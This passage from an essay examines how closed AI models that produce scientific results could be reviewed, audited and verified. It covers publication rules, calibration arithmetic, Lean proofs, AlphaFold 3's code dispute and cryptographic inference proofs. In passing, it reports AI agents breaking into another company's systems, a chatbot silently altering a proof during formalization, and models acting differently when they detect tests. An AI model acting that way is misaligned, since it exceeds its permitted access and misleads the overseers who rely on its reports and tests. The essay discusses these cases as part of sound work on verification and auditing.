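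Readers of these manuscripts cannot ask the model why a step holds or whether the method extends to another case. This is the main scientific drawback of keeping the model private, and unclear writing makes it worse. Bengio and colleagues expect a Scientist AI's theories to be easier to understand because its training favours short ones, but a short argument can still be hard to follow.

The mathematicians' complaints have mostly been about quality, credit and openness. Results in pure mathematics can rarely be used as weapons, so OpenAI could publish first and correct later without much danger. Cryptography is an exception, because a mathematical result can weaken the codes that protect bank accounts. Willison mentions that Anthropic had used Claude to discover cryptographic weaknesses shortly before OpenAI's August release. Publishing first would be riskier with a batch of 722 biology papers,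 because withdrawing a manuscript warns readers about errors but doesn't stop anyone from using dangerous information that is correct.

OpenAI handled a later result much more cautiously. On 26 October it released proofs on two further problems but withheld a 1,147-page proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of modern physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a committee of five physicists will decide what to do with the proof and wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. Mathematicians objected that keeping results secret makes needless errors more likely and risks creating an illusion of progress. OpenAI was thus criticised in the same month for publishing too much and too little. The objections are compatible because in both cases it had announced a result before others could properly assess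 it.

### Choosing a publication rule

These cases provide an example of each of the main rules an owner could adopt.

| Rule | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Anyone can use the results and look for errors | Nobody can recall a hazardous theory |
| Review before publication | The committee on uranium papers | Can stop a hazard before it spreads | Slow, and reviewers may miss combinations |
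| Delay | A plutonium paper held from 1941 to 1946 | Gives defenders time to prepare | Others may make the discovery meanwhile |
| Publish the result without the method | The first advice on the H5N1 papers | Warns people without giving instructions | Others cannot check it, and the result may be the hazard |
| Restricted circulation | The Yang–Mills proof | Some experts can examine the work | Copies can leak, and everyone else must trust the experts |

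If only the details of a theory are dangerous, the owner can remove them and publish the rest. For the wheat fungus, this might mean reporting that the disease is 96% likely to spread to barley within ten years, without explaining how. Farmers could then start planting other varieties. A saboteur would learn that the spread is possible, but would still have to work out how to cause it.

If the idea itself is dangerous, no edited version is safe, and the owner has to choose between delay and restricted circulation. Delay makes sense only if somebody uses the time to reduce the danger. The owner could give the theory to a few breeders first and publish it once resistant seed is available, with a fixed date for reviewing the decision in case the seed never arrives. Scientists also need assurance that they won't lose credit by waiting. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues sent a paper on the discovery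 of plutonium to *Physical Review* in January 1941, and the journal printed it in 1946 with the original date of receipt.

Most theories do not need this review. An account of how galaxies form or why concrete cracks should normally be published at once, and a month's review of each would waste time. Bostrom notes that the benefits of information may so far outweigh its harms that the best response to a hazard is often to ignore it. He also describes a norm hazard, the risk that convenient exceptions will weaken the habit of seeking and reporting the truth. An owner could limit that risk by naming in advance the few fields in which it reviews papers, such as pathogen biology, toxicology and cryptography, and publishing freely in all others. The owner would have to revise the list as the model found hazards in other fields.

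### Who should review the theories

A model's owner knows the most about it, but has its own reasons to publish or stay silent. OpenAI and Anthropic now use difficult mathematics as marketing, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars of computing on a set of famous problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. Information Age suggests that the October release could also help OpenAI's planned stock market launch. A company in such a race has a strong reason to announce an impressive theory before a rival does, and its cautious reviewers would be under pressure to finish quickly.

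A company may also call a theory dangerous because it wants to keep it secret for profit. A theory that explained why certain drugs damage the liver could be worth billions to a firm that designs drugs, and some of the same knowledge might help someone poison people. Bostrom observes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. He discusses, without committing to it, the idea of involving outsiders in decisions about which knowledge to promote, because scholars tend to think their own field deserves support.

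After more than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement criticising how OpenAI had announced an earlier result, an independent group of mathematicians formed and published recommendations on 29 September. OpenAI consulted the group before the October release and says it followed the group's guidelines. But Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem, both of which the group had asked for. Engadget also says the group confirmed the results, whereas International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed them. Naming outside advisers can make a release seem more credible even when they have checked very little of it.

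A review panel for hazardous theories would need more than advisory power. It should be able to delay a paper against the owner's wishes and to order the release of one withheld without good reason. Its members should come from several fields and include people who work on defence against these hazards, and the owner should not choose or pay them directly. The split vote on Fouchier's paper suggests that even well-informed members will disagree, so the panel should decide in advance how large a majority it needs to hold a paper back.

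The panel would also have to see the theories the owner does not plan to publish. Otherwise the owner could avoid review by never submitting a valuable theory, and nobody outside would know it existed. A complete record of the owner's queries to the model would let the panel look for such omissions, but the panel would have to guard that record as carefully as the theories.

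## Checking scientific claims made by a model that others cannot run

A review panel may decide a theory is safe to publish, but readers still need to know whether to believe it. Suppose the owner of a predictor reports a 90% probability that a new compound, K, protects the liver from a drug's side effects. A pharmacologist who cannot run the model might want to check four things.

| What needs checking | What the checker needs | Access to the model |
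|---|---|---|
| Whether the claim is true | A proof or an experiment | None |
| Whether the stated reasoning supports it | The explanation trace and knowledge of the field | None |
| Whether the model is calibrated | Many predictions recorded before anyone knew the outcomes | An account, if the checker is to choose the questions |
| Whether this model produced the claim | Evidence from the computers that ran it | The owner's cooperation, but not the weights |

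A model's calibration, the truth of its claims and the soundness of its arguments need separate checks. A perfectly calibrated model is still wrong on about 10% of the statements to which it assigns 90% probability, and a true claim can come with a bad argument.

In the second check, a pharmacologist can judge whether the statements in a trace are true and make K's benefit likely, but can't tell from the text whether those statements helped produce the 90%. In a Scientist AI they should, because the system averages over them to reach its answer. An auditor on the owner's premises could confirm that the software works this way.

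### Proof in mathematics

Mathematicians can often check a model's claim without access to the model. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a result by an unreleased version of Claude about the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised this bound to 67.2%. Two Anthropic mathematicians validated the paper, two outside experts examined it, and Claude helped write a machine-checkable version in Lean. Anyone with the Lean file can check the theorem without a Claude account.

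Writing Lean proof files used to be very slow. In September 2026, an internal Anthropic model produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Mathematicians had expected this to take years.

A Lean proof confirms the theorem stated in the file, but not necessarily the argument in the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. When asked to put this argument into Lean, the chatbot used the right factors without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might have concluded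 that the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In one place, the estimate in the written paper is stronger than the one the Lean code establishes. They say only that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. The gap matters to mathematicians who want to reuse the method as well as the theorem. Somebody also has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same thing as the paper's theorem, and *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes verifying an entire research paper as largely an open problem.

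### Replication in the laboratory

Nobody can tell from a file alone whether K protects the liver. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution can cost almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

Suppose the drug damages the liver in 10% of patients and K is meant to cut this to 5%. By the usual statistical standard, a trial needs about 430 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting and following them could take years.

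Even then the result may not settle the matter. Suppose the trial finds no benefit, and that a trial of this kind would report a benefit 5% of the time if K did nothing. Starting from the predictor's 90%, the two explanations compare as follows:

K works and the trial missed it: 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.180

K does not work: 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095

The probability that K works is still 0.180 ÷ 0.275, or about 65%. A second failed trial of the same size would lower it to about 29%. Someone who distrusts the predictor would start from a lower probability and give up on K sooner, so how to interpret the trial depends partly on whether the model is calibrated.

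Replication is hardest for the claims an owner has most reason to restrict. If a model predicts that a virus could spread in a new way, few laboratories could test this safely, and the test might create the danger.

### A calibration audit

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a predicted probability was right. Suppose the predictor gives a dam an 85% chance of holding through a wet spring, and the dam holds. That result is consistent with 85%, but also with 60% or 99%, and it favours 85% over 60% by a factor of only 1.4 (0.85 ÷ 0.60). If the dam fails, the 85% could still have been right, because a calibrated model's 85% predictions should fail about 15% of the time.

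An auditor therefore needs many statements. Take 100 that the model put at 90% and whose outcomes are now known:

Expected number true: 100 × 0.90 = 90

Standard deviation: √(100 × 0.90 × 0.10) = 3

A calibrated model would get between 87 and 93 right about three-quarters of the time. It would get 80 or fewer right only about once in 500 audits, so a score of 80 is strong evidence of overconfidence. A score of 98 or more is about equally unlikely and would suggest that the model is too cautious.

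These figures assume the outcomes are independent. Suppose instead that the 100 statements cover ten families of compounds, with ten statements about each, and that each family's members succeed or fail together. The audit then contains only ten independent results. A calibrated model would score 80 or less about a quarter of the time, because two failed families are enough to lower the score to 80. An auditor should spread the questions over unrelated subjects, or count each family once.

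The owner must also commit to the predictions before anyone knows the outcomes. Suppose an overconfident predictor makes 1,000 predictions, each with 90% confidence, and 800 come true. An owner that chose what to publish afterwards could present 90 of the successes with 10 of the failures, and the predictor would look perfectly calibrated. For the same reason, the number of problems OpenAI attempted was an important part of its release of 722 manuscripts.

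An owner that wants to keep its predictions secret for a while can publish a hash of them, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. When the owner later releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the predictions haven't changed. The owner could still register several contradictory lists and reveal only the best, so an independent registry should record every list and require the owner to reveal them all. Each prediction also needs a date and an agreed test, because people could disagree about whether a claim like "K protects the liver" had proved correct.

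Protein scientists have run blind tests like this since 1994. The organisers of a contest called CASP ask teams to predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out, or soon will work out, but have not published. AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin in 2020, which gave biologists good reason to believe in its accuracy months before DeepMind released the code and they could run it themselves.

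A public audit of a Scientist AI would miss the predictions that the guardrail classifies as dangerous and withholds. The model could be well calibrated on questions about bridges but badly calibrated on questions about toxins, and outsiders would be unable to tell. A vetted auditor would have to score the withheld predictions in private.

### What happened with AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs. Nature published the paper describing it in May 2024 without the code, although the journal's policy required authors to make code promptly available to readers (essay in Undark, 2024). Outsiders could use a web server that allowed ten predictions a day.

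Ten scientists protested in an open letter. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for Nature and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues wrote in *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* that the server couldn't make predictions about new drug-like molecules, so nobody could test one of the paper's central claims. The published pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms in ordinary language, would take months to turn into a working program.

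Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied that the journal sometimes accepts restrictions on code and considers biosecurity, among other things, when it does (Retraction Watch, *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind protein*, 2024). DeepMind had said that a web server struck the right balance between helping research and protecting its business interests, according to a Nature extract in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the model to discover drugs.

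DeepMind soon promised to release the AlphaFold 3 code within six months, and did so on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could request the weights. Goddard (2024) told colleagues in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* that approval took two or three days.

By then Baidu, ByteDance and the start-up Chai Discovery had already built their own versions, according to CBIRT, a bioinformatics site. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released another, Boltz-1, that same month under a licence that allows commercial use. An academic consortium released a preview of OpenFold3 in October 2025.

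These rebuilt models show that the method works, and they gave drug companies a tool that DeepMind had kept from them. But checking whether DeepMind's own model produced the results in the paper requires the original weights. Rebuilding was feasible because the training data were largely public and a start-up could afford the computing. If a Scientist AI costs billions to train, journals can't count on anyone rebuilding it.

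### Reviewer accounts and journal rules

The easiest remedy for Dunbrack's problem is a reviewer account that lets a referee query the model. The account should accept the referee's own inputs and allow enough predictions for a proper test. At ten predictions a day, a test that needs 400 would take 40 days. The journal should open the account in its own name, because the model's owner could otherwise identify an anonymous referee from the login.

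The account should also give access to a frozen copy of the version described in the paper. If the owner improves the model every month, a referee who gets a different answer can't tell whether the paper was wrong or the model has changed.

In the AlphaFold 3 dispute, Wankowicz and colleagues accused Nature of failing to enforce its written policies on code for both reviewers and readers. Skipper, the journal's editor-in-chief, replied that reviewers had received pseudocode instead. Pseudocode lets reviewers judge whether a method is sensible, but not whether the model is as accurate as the paper claims.

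Mathematicians have since raised the same problem. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, calls for action on the use of AI in mathematical research but does not oblige journals to reject papers. IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* reports that one of the declaration's organisers, Rodrigo Ochigame, complained of closed access and missing information about methods after an internal OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture.

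### What auditors need to see

An auditor with more time and access than a referee could run the calibration audit and study the model's internals. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much each kind of access helps. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the auditors' size, how much of the target model they had access to, and how many queries they could make.

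How much access to a model's internals helped depended on the task. Asking more questions and using more computing power helped more than seeing the internals when estimating whether a model treats two groups of people differently. Access to the internals was decisive for detecting a developer that passed off the response to one input as the response to another. For catching language models in lies, access to one hidden layer was crucial, but access to more was not, and it did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

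A calibration audit most resembles the first task, since it estimates an average from many answers. An owner could probably support a good audit by giving the auditor an ordinary account with a high query limit, without exposing the weights. An auditor who suspects the owner of tampering with the answers would need more access. The first two experiments used small classifiers, though, so they are only a rough guide to a large predictor.

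Real audits can fall well short of this. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigation covered seven questions agreed in advance, that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors get much broader access, with permissive query limits as a minimum, and that they see internal risk assessments and records of decisions.

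Bengio and colleagues warn in the safety report that language models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so auditors cannot assume that good behaviour in a test will last. Testing a predictor on questions about the future avoids much of this problem, because these are real questions that nobody can answer yet.

### Proving which model answered

A valid proof is convincing even if nobody knows who found it, but a 90% probability given without supporting reasoning deserves trust only if it comes from the model with the track record. An owner could pass the audit with its best model and then serve one that is cheaper to run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists possible substitutes, including a smaller model, a compressed copy and a fine-tuned variant.

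Customers can check whether a provider has switched models by comparing answers. The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78% of complete substitutions. When the model was the same, the test flagged only 8% of cases with a slight change in the randomness of word choice, but 61% of cases with a different level of reasoning effort. A flag is therefore a reason to ask the provider questions, but it doesn't prove cheating.

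Stronger evidence has to come from the computer that ran the model. A secure enclave can prove which program it is running, but Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that this shifts trust to the chip's manufacturer. Song also notes that a receipt signed by the provider comes from the party under suspicion, and that outsiders can't rerun a closed model to check its answer.

A cryptographic proof avoids all three problems. The owner first publishes a kind of fingerprint, called a commitment, that commits the owner to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, the owner supplies a proof that those weights produce that answer to the question asked. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

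Until recently, proving that a particular model produced an output was far too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) concluded that proofs for frontier models still needed more research, and none of the four vendors it examined offered them. In November, Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype they tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one graphics processor, and checking a proof takes 17 seconds, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Per processor, proving took 72 to 94 times as long as running the model normally.

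Anthropic's FlashProve prototype has serious limits. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that it handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time and covers a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic and no random choices. Ordinary models round their calculations differently, and Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the provable version's first choice at every token. Anthropic has no plans yet to use FlashProve in its own services, according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*.

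A rival system handles up to 16,384 tokens, and producing a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answer. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, warns that its proofs reveal a little about the weights and that about 20,000 of them would expose a closed model's weights, so the system suits only models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, although the time it takes to produce a proof might leak something about them.

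A scientific predictor would be easier to cover with proofs than a chatbot because its main output is one number, it doesn't need to choose words at random, and a scientist can wait for the proof. At FlashProve's speed, a proof covering 1,024 tokens would take about nine seconds, but a 1,500-word explanation trace would exceed that length. The owner could serve the whole-number version of the model from the start, so that answers and proofs always agree. The owner would then have to audit that version's calibration, because converting a model to whole numbers can reduce its accuracy. Solberg found that the whole-number version of one model chose the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions.

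Such a proof would show where an answer came from, but not how many other answers the owner had discarded. An owner could word a question about K in fifty ways, get fifty slightly different probabilities and publish the highest with a valid proof. Registering the wording in advance would prevent this.

### Whether closed models can support open science

Many scientists think that none of these measures is good enough. The essayist in Undark did not see how anyone could verify research without the tools behind it, and thought the AlphaFold 3 paper should have stayed a preprint, or even a blog post, until the materials were available. Wankowicz and colleagues argued that companies are free to profit from their models but should not use a journal's reputation to promote results that others cannot reproduce or build on. IBTimes UK reports the same objection to OpenAI's free accounts for scientists,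 which leave the weights closed.

Science already depends on instruments most scientists will never operate. Nobody outside CERN could repeat the search for the Higgs boson, yet physicists accepted the discovery in 2012 because two teams with different detectors had found the same particle. If a closed model predicts that a treatment will protect the liver and two hospitals confirm that it does, doctors can use the treatment without seeing the model's weights.

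This reply works for claims about the world but not for claims about the model, such as how often it is right. The AlphaFold 3 paper was largely a claim about the model. The reply also overlooks how much physicists know about their detectors, whose designs are public. A journal could reasonably publish the finding about K like any other, with the trial data, but require a paper about the predictor's accuracy to include an outside audit of predictions registered in advance.

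Companies might respond to strict rules by not publishing at all. The Fraser Lab, whose head co-wrote the letter, dismissed this argument as a canard, and DeepMind released its code after the protest. But DeepMind was mainly protecting a business, and it could satisfy academics while still refusing drug companies. An owner that withholds weights because they are dangerous can't make that compromise so easily, since one leaked academic copy would defeat the purpose. In that case, an independent audit may be the most that scientists can get.
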